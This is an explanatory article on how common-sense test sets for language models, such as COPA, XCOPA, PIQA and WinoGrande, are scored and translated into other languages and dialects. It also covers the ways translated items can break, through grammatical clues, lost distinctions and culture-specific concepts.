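# Translated and Dialect Versions of Common-Sense Tests for Language Models: How They Are Built and What They Measure

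## What is a common-sense test item, and how is it scored?

Common-sense tests for language models are sets of short multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as what probably happens to a man who loses his balance on a ladder. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers use the tests to find out how much everyday knowledge the model has learned from that text. Most well-known tests were first written in English, and most versions in other languages are translations of the English items. A few dialect versions now exist too.

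An *item* is one test question with its answer options and correct label. A *language variety* is any form of a language, whether a standard language or a dialect. The *standard language* is the variety with codified spelling and grammar, which schools teach and officials write. A *dialect* is the variety of a region or community, and it often has no fixed spelling. *DIALECT-COPA* (Ljubešić, Galant and colleagues, 2024) reports that a speaker of the Slovenian dialect of Cerkno may write the word for water as *voda*, *uoda* or *woda*. A *parallel test* consists of the same items translated into each variety. A *native test* consists of items originally written in the variety being tested.

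### One item from COPA

Roemmele, Bejan and Gordon published the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) in 2011, and translators have since put it into more than thirty languages. One of its 1,000 items has the premise "The man lost his balance on the ladder" and the question "What happened as a result?" The two alternatives are that he fell off the ladder and that he climbed up it.

The premise mentions neither height nor gravity. A reader has to know that a man on a ladder is above the ground, that balance keeps him there, and that climbing higher takes more of it. Even with this knowledge, the reader can't be certain which alternative is true, because the man might have grabbed a rung, steadied himself and kept climbing. Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012) point out in *SemEval-2012 Task 7* that both alternatives are conceivable and the premise entails neither, yet people choose between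 them without difficulty. *XCOPA* (Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020), a translation of COPA into eleven languages, likewise describes common sense as ranking possibilities by plausibility, not just knowing what is possible.

A COPA item describes an invented situation, so its label records which alternative people find more likely, and the only evidence for the label is that people agree on it. For English COPA, two raters agreed very well. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters that discounts agreement by luck, was 0.965, where 1 is perfect. They differed on 26 of the 1,000 items, which the test's makers replaced with new items that the raters agreed on.

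In other items, the test-taker has to identify a cause. For example, one item says that a man fell unconscious and asks whether this happened because the assailant hit him on the head or because the assailant took his wallet. Both events belong to the same robbery, but only the blow explains why he fell unconscious. Roemmele and Gordon (2024), in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, explain that this overlap is deliberate and that the wrong alternative is the hard part to write. It needs some link in meaning or time to the premise, but no clear causal link. Otherwise a program could pick the right answer from which words tend to appear together.

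### From 65% to 99% in English

The early systems chose the alternative whose words were more strongly associated with the premise. They measured this with pointwise mutual information, a statistic that compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would by chance. With counts from the English books in Project Gutenberg, this method got 58.8% right, against 50% for guessing. Gordon, Bejan and Sagae (2011), in *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories*, took their counts from personal stories on weblogs and reached 65.4%. The kind of text seems to have mattered much more than the amount. Using ten million stories instead of one million raised the score only from 65.2% to 65.4%, or one more correct answer on a 500-item test.

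Later papers sometimes credit the 65.4% to the 2012 SemEval contest, where COPA was a shared task. The best contest entry scored 63.4%, and 65.4% was the best published result at the time. Gordon and colleagues put human accuracy at 99% and found the machine results discouraging. They doubted that the information needed to answer COPA items would be easy to find in large collections of text.

Later results have weakened that doubt. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) made COPA one of eight tasks in a general test of English understanding. The original COPA had 500 development items, 500 test items and no training data. SuperGLUE uses 400 items for training, 100 for development and 500 for testing, and most later versions keep that split. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, scored 70.6% after training on the 400 items, while the best result from other work was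 84.4%. Another model reached 90.6% in 2019. In October 2022, Vega v2, a system described in *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022), scored 99.4%, answering 497 of the 500 test items correctly.

English COPA is therefore a solved test, but it is less clear what solving it proves. The test items are on the public web, and Roemmele and Gordon concede that models may have been trained on them. The presence of test items, or close versions of them, in a model's training data is called *contamination*.

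### Two related formats

Each item in *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) gives a physical goal and two solutions, and the model picks the better one. For making an outdoor pillow, for instance, the choice is between blowing into a tin can and blowing into a trash bag, then tying it with a rubber band. Paid writers looked at pages from a do-it-yourself website and wrote a goal, a solution and a subtly wrong "trick", which produced over 16,000 training items. In roughly 60% of items, the two solutions differ by only a word or two. People got 95% right, and the best model at the time got 77%. Here too, the "correct" answer can be merely preferable, as in an item on setting all the clocks in a house where the worse option is to have a helper stand at a solar clock and yell out the time.

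WinoGrande asks the model to fill a blank with one of two nouns or names that occur earlier in the sentence. In one item, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, and the model must choose who had less time to get ready for school. The answer is Robert, but changing "less" to "more" makes it Samuel. Many items come in such pairs, which makes it harder to answer from word associations alone. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, gathered about 44,000 items, then used an algorithm to remove those whose answers simple classifiers could predict from statistical patterns. People scored 94% and the best model at the time scored 79.1%. The model that scored 90.6% on COPA had been trained on WinoGrande, and Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues took that result partly as a warning that the older tests were overstating what machines knew. Because the test labels are not public, researchers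 usually report results on the 1,267 validation items, as *WinoWhat* (2025) notes. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023.

### Two ways to get an answer out of a model

BERT and similar models learned the task from training items and then scored each option. Researchers mostly test newer models without this training. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, contains no solved examples in a *zero-shot* test and a few in a *few-shot* test. Researchers must then turn the model's output into a choice between the options, which they commonly do in one of two ways.

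One method asks how probable each option is as a continuation of the prompt. The model works through the option token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns each token a probability given everything before it. The log-probability of the option is the sum

log P(option | prompt) = Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens).

Each token's log-probability is at most zero, so extra tokens cannot raise the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage. The usual remedy is to divide the total by the option's length. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test in over 100 languages, divides by the number of bytes.

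An invented item shows how much this can matter. The premise is "The kettle boiled dry", and the question asks for the result. The right alternative is "The smell of hot metal filled the kitchen." (42 bytes), and the wrong one is "I drank tea." (12 bytes). Suppose the model's log-probabilities are as follows.

| Alternative | Log-probability | Bytes | Log-probability per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smell of hot metal filled the kitchen. | −21.0 | 42 | −0.50 |
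| I drank tea. | −12.0 | 12 | −1.00 |

The tea option has the higher raw total. With natural logarithms, the difference of 9 makes it about 8,000 times as probable as the hot metal option. But the hot metal option scores higher per byte, so the same probabilities are marked right under one scoring method and wrong under the other. Dividing by length doesn't always help. A long, wrong option full of stock phrases can get a misleadingly high average because its later words are easy to guess from its earlier ones. Test writers can reduce these problems by keeping the two options close in length.

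In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and a Thai letter three. Per-byte scores are therefore not comparable across scripts, though this hardly matters within an item, where both options share a script.

In the other method, the model writes an answer and a short program reads it. Roemmele and Gordon did this with COPA in a 4-shot test. Their prompt shows four solved items, each ending in a sentence that names the more plausible alternative by number, and then the new item, which stops just before the number. The model writes up to four tokens, and the program looks for a "1" or a "2". Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, got 97.6% this way. Larger models did not always score higher. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, got 57.6%, while Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion, got 90.2%. Every output contained a 1 or a 2, so BLOOM's low score was not due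 to missing answers. It may reflect trouble matching numbers to sentences rather than poor knowledge of cause and effect, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

The available scoring methods depend partly on the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, whether or not its training data are public. Its users can read off any probability. A *closed model* is available only through its owner's service, and its weights and training data are undisclosed. If the service returns only text, only the written answer can be scored. *Global PIQA* uses log-probabilities for models that haven't been trained to follow instructions and written answers for the rest, which include most closed models. Comparing a closed model's written answers with an open-weight model's log-probabilities therefore compares the scoring methods as well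 as the models.

### How much a score can wobble

A test is a sample of the items that its authors might have written, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates how different. For an accuracy p on n items it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 50% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points. At 90% on 100 items, it is √(0.09/100), or 3 points. The plausible values usually lie within two standard errors of the score, so a model that scores 90% on a 100-item test could easily have a true accuracy of 84% or 96%. The 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, the smaller of the two that Roemmele and Gordon tested, scored 53.2% on COPA's 500 test items. That is about one and a half standard errors above 50%, too small a difference to count as evidence that the model has any knowledge of causes.

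Comparing two systems on the same items takes more care, because the gap between their scores depends only on the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose one system beats another by ten items out of 500, a gap of 2 points. If it got ten items right that the other missed, and the other got none right that it missed, the standard error of the gap is about 0.6 points and the lead is probably real. If those counts were 90 and 80, the standard error is about 2.6 points and the lead could easily be due to chance. Gordon's web page *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)* provides a program for this comparison. It randomly swaps answers between the two systems thousands of times and counts how often this produces a gap as large as the real one. By that test, the 65.4% of 2011 was not significantly better than the 63.4% of 2012. The same item-by-item comparison works between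 two languages if the test is parallel, but not between two native tests, which have no matching items.

Accuracy also depends on how many options there are. The *chance level*, the accuracy to expect from guessing, is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses blindly on the others. Its accuracy will be k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for k gives the chance-corrected score:

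(accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance).

An accuracy of 80% becomes k = 0.60 on a two-option test and 0.73 on a four-option one. Real models' answers do not divide neatly into known and guessed, and a model that wrong options mislead into doing worse than random guessing scores below zero. k is therefore better treated as a common scale than as a literal count of the items a model answers without guessing. The early COPA results look much worse on this scale than as percentages.

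| System on English COPA | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts from books, 2011 | 58.8% | 2.2 | 0.18 |
| Word counts from weblog stories, 2011 | 65.4% | 2.1 | 0.31 |
| BERT, 2019 | 70.6% | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| Best outside result in SuperGLUE, 2019 | 84.4% | 1.6 | 0.69 |
| Vega v2, 2022 | 99.4% | 0.3 | 0.99 |

Correcting a score for chance also increases its standard error. With two answer options, the correction doubles both the score's distance from chance and its standard error. A score of 90% on a 100-item test has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which becomes 0.06 on the corrected score of 0.80.

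## How was XCOPA translated, and what cheaper methods followed?

A translated item is useful only if the alternative that was correct in English is still correct in the new language. Ponti and colleagues designed XCOPA's translation procedure to preserve the correct answer, and the translators of the Croatian, Serbian, Macedonian and dialect versions of COPA later followed the same guidelines. Other teams translated COPA and similar tests more cheaply, but each omitted at least one of XCOPA's checks.

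### The choice of languages

XCOPA consists of COPA's 100 development items (renamed validation items) and 500 test items, translated into Estonian, Haitian Creole, Indonesian, Italian, Eastern Apurímac Quechua, Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. Ponti and colleagues left the 400 training items in English because they wanted to know whether a model that learned the task in English could do it in other languages.

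XCOPA covers languages chosen for their variety rather than for how much digital text exists in them. Languages with a lot of text online tend to come from a few families and regions, and what a model learns in one of them carries over easily to its relatives. A test that covered only those languages would overestimate how well the model does in other languages.

Three indices measure the variety of a sample. The typology index uses 103 yes-or-no features of grammar, such as whether the object follows the verb. If a share p of the languages has a feature, the entropy of that feature is

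H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when all the languages are alike and 1 when they split evenly. The index is the average over the 103 features. The family index is the number of language families divided by the number of languages. The geography index is the entropy of the sample's spread over six large regions of the world. Seven of XCOPA's languages belong to Eurasia, and Africa, North America, South America and the islands of Southeast Asia and the Pacific have one each, so the index is

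(7/11) log₂(11/7) + 4 × (1/11) log₂ 11 = 1.67.

A perfectly even spread over the six regions would give log₂ 6, or 2.58. (The paper prints the maximum as ln 6, which is 1.79, but its values are in base 2.)

Ponti and colleagues compared XCOPA with five other multilingual tests. TyDiQA, XQuAD and MLQA test question answering. In XNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in PAWS-X, it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing.

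| Test | Typology | Family | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| TyDiQA | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| XNLI | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| XQuAD | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0 |
| MLQA | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0 |
| PAWS-X | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0 |

XCOPA clearly leads TyDiQA only in geography. Its perfect family score depends on treating Haitian Creole, which takes most of its vocabulary from French, as a family of its own. If Haitian Creole were counted as Indo-European, like Italian, the score would be 10/11, about the same as TyDiQA's. XCOPA's typology score is also fairly low in absolute terms. A feature that ten of eleven languages share has an entropy of 0.44, so even this sample is rather uniform on the average feature.

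### One translator per language

Ponti and colleagues first tried crowd workers, who were fast and cheap but translated badly. They then hired one translator per language, a native speaker with fluent English and at least an undergraduate education. The translators earned £15 an hour on average, and each took 12 to 20 hours. That comes to £180 to £300 per language and at most two minutes per item, including labelling.

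Each translator worked alone in an online spreadsheet, with the English premise and alternatives on one line and an empty line below for the translation. The translator first decided which alternative was more plausible in English, then translated all three sentences so that this alternative remained the right one. Translators therefore had to work out the causal link before choosing any words, and their decisions gave every item eleven independent labels.

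The guidelines in the paper's appendix cover three things that could damage an item:

- **Repeated words.** If an English word occurs in both the premise and an alternative, the translator uses the same word each time. One premise says that friends decided to share a hamburger, and both alternatives mention the hamburger again. With two different words for it, one alternative might look more closely related to the premise than the other for no good reason.
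- **Time.** The translation keeps the order of events and the difference between a finished event and a continuing one. In "My eyes became red and puffy", the change is complete, while the sobbing that caused it was going on at the time.
- **Missing concepts.** Where the target language has no word for something, such as a peach, the translator uses a loanword if most speakers would understand it. The next choice is a description ("a juicy fruit"), and the last is a more familiar substitute, such as the santol, a Southeast Asian fruit. The substitute has to be able to play the same part in the causal story.

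The paper's main text gives a different order for missing concepts, with description first and loanwords last, so it isn't clear which order the translators followed.

### What the translators agreed on

Fleiss' kappa does the same job as Cohen's kappa for more than two raters:

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ).

P is the probability that two randomly chosen raters give an item the same label, and Pₑ is the probability that they do so by chance. The eleven translators reached a kappa of 0.921 on the validation items and 0.911 on the test items. The two labels are about equally common, so Pₑ is close to 0.5, and a kappa of 0.911 means two translators typically agreed on about 96% of the test items.

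XCOPA's official label for an item is the one that at least six of the eleven translators chose. On the validation set, this majority label matched the original English label for all 100 items. On the test set, the Indonesian translator agreed with the majority on every item. The Quechua translator agreed least often, at 94.8%, and chose the other alternative on 26 of the 500 items. When a translator disagreed, XCOPA kept the majority label and left the translation unchanged. The published data mark the disputed items, so users can leave them out.

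Whether it is right to override the one person who knows the language depends partly on why that person disagreed. Ponti and colleagues looked at the 16 validation items on which at least one translator had disagreed. One translator dissented on ten of them, two on five and three on one. Ponti and colleagues judged 14 to be ambiguous in themselves. In one, a detective reveals an anomaly in a case, and the reader has to decide whether he then finalised his theory or scrapped it. They attributed the other two to culture, including one about why a judge pounded the gavel, which requires some knowledge of American trials.

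The numbers partly support this reading. The 16 items account for 23 dissenting labels out of 1,100, or 2.1%. If translators had made mistakes at random at that rate, about two items would have drawn two or more dissents, but six did. Some items therefore do seem ambiguous, while many of the ten with a single dissenter could be mistakes. In both cases the dissent is weak evidence about the translator's language, so following the majority is sensible. It also keeps the test parallel, since an item with different labels in different languages would no longer be the same item.

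But the translators chose all these labels for the English text, so their agreement shows only that eleven educated people with fluent English understood the English items in much the same way. Quechua speakers who read the Quechua sentences might choose different alternatives, and the translators' fluent English probably made them more familiar with American customs than most of those speakers are. The labels also can't be used to detect whether a translation blurred the causal link, because the translator chose the label before translating.

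Ponti and colleagues checked the translated text in only one of the eleven languages, Italian. Four native speakers labelled the items, with a kappa of 0.926 on the validation set and 0.917 on the test set, almost the same as for the English text. This is better evidence than the translators' own labels, but Italian is an easy case because daily life in Italy is much closer to American life than life in the Peruvian highlands is. Kappa also measures how much the four speakers agreed with each other rather than with the official labels.

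If all 26 of the Quechua translator's dissenting labels reflect how Quechua speakers see the events, a model that judged exactly as those speakers do would score 94.8%. This difference hardly mattered for the models of 2020, which scored close to 50% in Quechua, but it would matter a lot when comparing two models that both score about 95%.

The Croatian, Serbian and Macedonian translators also labelled the English items before translating them, and they translated all 1,000, including the training set. According to Ljubešić and colleagues, the Serbian and Macedonian translators matched every English label and the Croatian translator disagreed with one. At the average rate of disagreement in XCOPA's test set, each would have disagreed with about 24. This large difference has no obvious explanation. These labels, too, are for the English text rather than the translations.

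### Correcting a machine translation in Estonian

In *post-editing*, a person corrects a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. Kuulmets, Tättar and Fishel (2022) used it in *Estonian Language Understanding* to make EstCOPA, a second Estonian version of COPA. They translated all 1,000 items with MTee, a system built for the Estonian government. An editor then made the sentences sound natural, kept the tenses consistent and checked each sentence against the others in its item. The editor saw the question but not the label.

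The editor inserted, deleted, replaced or moved about one word in every four, which gives a translation error rate of 0.26. Kuulmets and colleagues take this as a sign that the machine translation was already good. That may be true of the average sentence, but COPA sentences are so short that one wrong word can ruin an item. In "I pricked myself with the pin", MTee translated "pin" as "pencil case", which the editor changed to "needle".

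To check the labels, the editor later answered the 100 translated validation items and agreed with the original label on 99. Unlike the XCOPA translators' labels, the editor's are for the Estonian text, but they come from one person who had already worked through every item. Kuulmets and colleagues assume a similar rate of agreement for the other 900 items. One mismatch in 100 is compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to about 5%, or about 25 items in the test set.

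XCOPA also has an Estonian set, so researchers can test the same models on both versions of the same 500 items. Kuulmets and colleagues did this with four models they had trained on a mixture of English and machine-translated Estonian items.

| Model | XCOPA Estonian | EstCOPA | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EstBERT | 58.6% | 59.0% | +0.4 |
| EstBERT, longer input | 57.0% | 59.0% | +2.0 |
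| XLM-R | 56.6% | 57.2% | +0.6 |
| XLM-R Large | 73.8% | 75.6% | +1.8 |

The post-edited version looks slightly easier, by 1.2 points on average. This may be because the models had trained on MTee's output, and the post-edited items also began as MTee output. Models without this training mostly did slightly worse on EstCOPA than on XCOPA, but they all scored between 49% and 55%, so they were more or less guessing on both. Even the 1.8-point difference for XLM-R Large is only nine items. The comparison gives no good reason to think that post-editing made a worse test, though only one of the models was strong enough for its scores to be much evidence.

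Post-editing saves some of the translator's time, but it can't save much money on COPA, since XCOPA's full human translation of 600 items cost at most £300. The drawback is that EstCOPA relies on one person's judgement, while XCOPA has eleven labels per item.

*DUMB* (2023), a set of tests for Dutch models, includes a version of COPA made in a similar way. Google Translate produced the Dutch text, and people then corrected it in two passes. They first checked each sentence as a translation, then checked whether the sentences of each item fitted together and still supported the label. The second pass can catch translation damage that labelling in English can't detect. But it is a weaker test than having people answer the items without seeing the labels, because a reader who knows the intended answer can usually find a way to make sense of it.

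### Human translation with fewer checks

The Slovene COPA comes from a project to translate the whole SuperGLUE collection into Slovene. Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja (2022), in *Slovene SuperGLUE Benchmark*, could afford human translation for only about 120,000 words. COPA was short enough for people to translate all 1,000 items. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of text, people translated only 92 of the 9,427 training items, and Google's system translated the full set.

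Ljubešić and colleagues note that the Slovene translators worked under looser rules than XCOPA's and did not label the items before translating them. Skipping this step saves the time needed to answer 1,000 easy questions, but it leaves no record of whether the translators understood each item as its writers intended, and no list of disputed items that users could exclude.

Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja also tested whether human translation of training data was worth the money, by training four models on a human translation of COPA and on Google's translation of the same items. Average accuracy was 56.0% with the human translation and 54.8% with Google's. SloBERTa, a model trained only on Slovene, gained 3.6 points from the human translation, while two of the other models did slightly better with Google's. Kuulmets and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from post-editing their Estonian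 training items. Adding the original English items to the machine-translated ones helped XLM-R Large far more, raising its score from 57.4% to 73.8%. These results suggest that a small translation budget is better spent on the test items.

In *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind*, Doddapaneni, Aralikatte and colleagues (2022) had COPA's 500 test items translated into 18 languages of India by native speakers on monthly salaries. To avoid bias, the project split the items into sentences, shuffled the sentences before assigning them to translators, and reassembled the items afterwards.

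Shuffling prevents one kind of bias, because a translator who doesn't know which sentences belong together can't make the right alternative sound more natural than the wrong one. But it makes XCOPA's first two guidelines almost impossible to follow. Someone who translates "They cut the hamburger in half" on its own doesn't know which word for hamburger appears in the premise, who "they" are, or what happened before. Doddapaneni and colleagues don't describe anyone labelling the items, either in English or after the translated sentences were regrouped.

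This makes low scores hard to interpret. Accuracy on this test was 25.9% lower in Santali than in Hindi and 17.7% lower in Sindhi. Doddapaneni and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of training text, scripts that few other languages share, and no closely related languages in the training data. These reasons are plausible, especially for Santali, for which they had only four million tokens of text, compared with six billion for Hindi. But some items may have stopped making sense once their sentences were put back together, and there are no labels from Santali speakers to rule this out.

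### Translation by language models

By 2026, language models could take over most of the editor's work as well. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, built a fully automated pipeline and used it to translate WinoGrande and three other English tests, though not COPA, into eight languages of Eastern and Southern Europe. A model sees the question and its answer options together, because translating them separately had caused grammatical mismatches in earlier tests. The pipeline offers four methods:

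- **Self-check.** The model translates the item once. In a new conversation, a model can then look for errors and correct them.
- **Best-of-N.** The model writes N different translations, gives each a score from 1 to 10 and keeps the best.
- **Universal Self-Improvement.** The model writes N translations and then combines their best parts into one. This takes N + 1 calls to the model per item.
- **Translation Ranking.** The model writes N translations and ranks them N times, then corrects the winner with the others in view. This takes 2N + 1 calls.

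The method repeats the ranking because models tend to favour a translation for its position in the list. In a Ukrainian trial with five candidates, the one listed second got an average rank of 2.06 and the one listed fifth got 3.93. The order therefore rotates between rounds until each candidate has been in every position once, which should roughly cancel the advantage.

With five candidates, the combining method needs 7,602 calls for WinoGrande's 1,267 validation items, and the ranking method needs 13,937. The cost of these calls replaces translators' wages in every language, and the same pipeline can run again whenever a better model comes out. But no speaker of the language answers the translated items. Only COMET, a program that estimates translation quality, and another language model check the translations. For MMLU, a large set of exam questions, that model rated the new Ukrainian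 version better than an existing one on 8,750 of 14,042 items and worse on 2,016.

Yukhymenko and colleagues also count higher scores as evidence of better translation. Models scored 3.4 points higher on their WinoGrande than on existing translations, averaged over the eight languages. This is partly reasonable, because bad translations make items harder to answer, but a translation can also raise scores by giving the answer away. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) reports that a manual check of machine-translated items found some that could be solved by grammar alone. Yukhymenko and colleagues knew of this problem and dealt with it in Ukrainian by printing all the possible verb endings instead of only the one that fits the answer. Even so, a higher score doesn't show whether a translation is better or just gives away more answers.

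In their Bulgarian results, average accuracy across four models on WinoGrande was 54.2% with an older automated translation, 60.2% with the new pipeline and 62.7% with a professional translation. If higher scores mean better translation, the pipeline closed most of the gap between the older version and the professional one, but the professional one was still better. Yukhymenko and colleagues accept that some tests still need people. However, the same models scored higher on the automated versions of two of the other tests. The pipeline used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, cheap models that newer ones have long since surpassed, so the remaining gap may be smaller by now.

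Other projects use models to decide which items a person should read. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) applied automated checks to EU20, five English tests machine-translated into 20 European languages with DeepL without a thorough quality check. It recommends using such checks to find the items that need attention first, but not to replace expert review. NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, which also worked on the 18-language COPA, describe a fuller process in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026). Their pipeline translates the items, checks the translations automatically and corrects the poor ones, and native speakers then review selected items. This review can miss a fluent mistranslation that has passed the automatic check.

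## Which items break in translation, and why?

An item can break even if each of its sentences is translated fairly. It works only if one option fits better than the other and the reader can tell which only from knowledge of the world. WinoGrande items are especially likely to break because both options have to fit the same gap. In COPA, each alternative is a complete sentence with its own verb, so grammar reveals less about the answer, and most problems come from vocabulary, customs and tense.

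### Grammar that gives the answer away

In one WinoGrande item, a girl on a date eats less beans than meat "because the _ made her full". The English verb "made" fits both beans and meat. OpenAI's GPT-4o translated it into Estonian as *tegi*, which is singular. *Liha* (meat) is singular but *oad* (beans) is plural, so only meat, the correct answer, fits the gap. A model can then get the item right from verb agreement alone. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* reports that human translators fixed this by writing that the girl's stomach got full *from* the missing food. The verb then agrees with "stomach", and both options take the same case ending (*ubadest*, *lihast*).

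Grammatical gender can give away the answer in other languages too. In another item, people worry that wine will ruin the bed and the blanket, but one of them isn't ruined. An older Ukrainian translation uses *bulo*, the neuter form of "was", which reveals that the answer is the bed, because the word for bed is neuter and the word for blanket is feminine. Yukhymenko and colleagues instead print every possible ending, which hides most of the clue. However, the participle after the verb still has the form that goes with *bulo*, and no Ukrainian would write such a sentence. If the ending fits the wrong option, the grammar misleads the model.

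Sometimes a translator has to choose what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) discusses a sentence about a gardener who used the shovel more than the rake "because it was poorly made". In German, "it" has to be *er* for the rake or *sie* for the shovel, so a translation program has to solve the item before translating it. If the program chooses correctly, any model that can match the pronoun to the noun of the same gender can find the answer. If it chooses wrongly, the German sentence means that the shovel was poorly made, and the label is wrong.

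It is harder to show that models exploit such clues. On the Slovene version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, the older test that WinoGrande is based on, SloBERTa scored 73.3%, against a baseline of 65.8% for always giving the most common answer. None of the English models in the same comparison beat the equivalent English baseline. Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that Slovene verbs, which mark gender, made some items easier. They may be right, but SloBERTa beat the baseline by only 11 items out of 146, and three other models did no better than the baseline on the same Slovene items.

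Translating the question and its options together prevents many of these mismatches, but *Global PIQA* had a language model translate them separately because a model that saw the whole item sometimes "corrected" the wrong answers, which could leave more than one right answer. Separate translation brought back the gender mismatches, along with oddities such as a year written in digits in one place and in words in another. Native speakers had to fix these by hand.

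### Distinctions that disappear or shift

The parallel part of *Global PIQA* began as 109 English questions with four possible answers each. Speakers of 131 language varieties corrected the machine translations and checked that the intended answer was still right and the others still wrong. The project then dropped six questions from every variety, some because the English was ambiguous and others because translation had made them ambiguous. One of the six involved the difference between melting sugar and dissolving it, and at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both.

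Speakers of varieties that use one word for melting and dissolving can still tell the two processes apart. A translator could write "melt in water" and "melt over heat", but the added words might well give the answer away.

Two other questions used compass directions. Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria, has no terms for north, south, east or west, so the project removed both questions from that version only, leaving 101 instead of 103. Urhobo, another Nigerian language, has colour words only for red, white and black. The translator adapted loanwords for blue and yellow, and the colour questions stayed in.

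Dropping a question from every version keeps the scores comparable. But the remaining questions rely on distinctions that nearly all 131 varieties can express, so the test provides little evidence of how well models perform when a language's distinctions differ from those of English.

In the opposite case, one English word becomes two. One SuperGLUE task asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "board" in the sense of meals and in the sense of planks nailed over a window. In Slovene these are *hrana* and *deske*, so the two sentences no longer share a word to ask about. Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja left the whole task out.

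In other cases the language has the distinction but the translator loses it. Wang and Hu (2026), in *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, found a way to detect this without knowing the language. They took premises from ACCORD, an English reasoning test, reversed each one, so that "refrigerator does cause ham to cook" became "refrigerator does not cause ham to cook", and translated both versions separately. If the two translations are identical, at least one must be wrong. With three open-weight translation models, this happened in Swahili for 63, 113 and 67 of 710 pairs, but never for more than five pairs in Spanish. Swahili can express negation, so these are the translators' errors. The English wording also contributed, since many premises contained strings like "ham_to_cook". In a second run with spaces instead of underscores, identical pairs fell from 63 to 31 among the 275 pairs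 affected, although Wang and Hu also changed another setting.

Common automatic checks are unreliable here. LaBSE, a program that scores how close two sentences are in meaning, accepted both translations in 78 of the 113 identical pairs from the worst translator. Translating the Swahili back into English and testing whether the result and the original implied each other worked far better, accepting both in only three pairs. Simpler checks miss more. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compared the numbers in nine translations of each item, which can reveal a missing number. But some Bengali and Chinese items kept the number and lost a detail attached to it, and a person had to read the items to notice.

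Translation can also make two answer options identical. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from a Slovene version of MMLU, where "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" both became "Ni napačno, ni napačno". If either is the correct answer, even a perfect reader has to guess between them.

A change in a word's range of meaning is harder to spot because the translation looks correct. In one WinoGrande item, the speaker prefers her own necklace to a friend's bracelet "because the _ is cheap". In English, "cheap" suggests poor quality as well as a low price, so the answer is the bracelet. The Estonian dictionary equivalent, *odav*, is mainly about price, and a low price is a good reason to prefer the necklace. The human translators used *maitsetu* (tacky), which makes the bracelet the answer again. Translating *odav* back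 into English would probably give "cheap", so a back-translation check would miss the problem.

### Gavels, parking meters and bowling balls

COPA's American writers took for granted many things that are unusual elsewhere. Ponti and colleagues list objects without a local name (bowling ball, hamburger), traffic rules (parallel parking, parking meter), institutions (mortgage, lobbyist) and idioms such as putting a caller on hold. XCOPA's translators disagreed about an item in which a judge pounds the gavel and the reader chooses whether the cause was an uproar in the courtroom or the jury announcing its verdict. Someone who has watched American courtroom dramas knows that the gavel is for restoring order, but to anyone else a verdict may seem an equally good reason to pound it.

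XCOPA's three remedies for such concepts can all change what the item tests:

- A paraphrase may contain the knowledge that the item is supposed to test. If a translator describes a gavel as "the hammer a judge uses to call for order", the item is solved.
- A substitute is safe only if it plays the same part in the story. The Tamil and Haitian Creole translators replaced "faucet" with their words for "pipe", which works for a leak but would not work for turning something off.
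- A loanword keeps the item the same on paper. The Tamil version has *paulin pantu* for "bowling ball", but a reader who has never seen one doesn't learn from the word that it is heavy.

The Estonian translators sometimes changed the scene. In one English item, Samantha lives in the city and Patricia lives in the desert, and the question is which of them thinks it common to see a cactus in the yard. In Estonian, Sandra lives on the mainland, Piret lives on an island, and the plant is a juniper, which Estonians associate with their islands. The item requires the same kind of reasoning, but it now depends on a fact about Estonia. In another item, they replaced the game Mortal Kombat with an Estonian board game, which doesn't affect the answer because the question is only who congratulates whom after a match.

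The number of items that need this treatment depends on how different the cultures are and on the translators' standards. The Estonian translators localised 3% of their items. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* cites an assessment by Alhanai and colleagues of WinoGrande translations into African languages, which found 20.6% of items culturally inappropriate.

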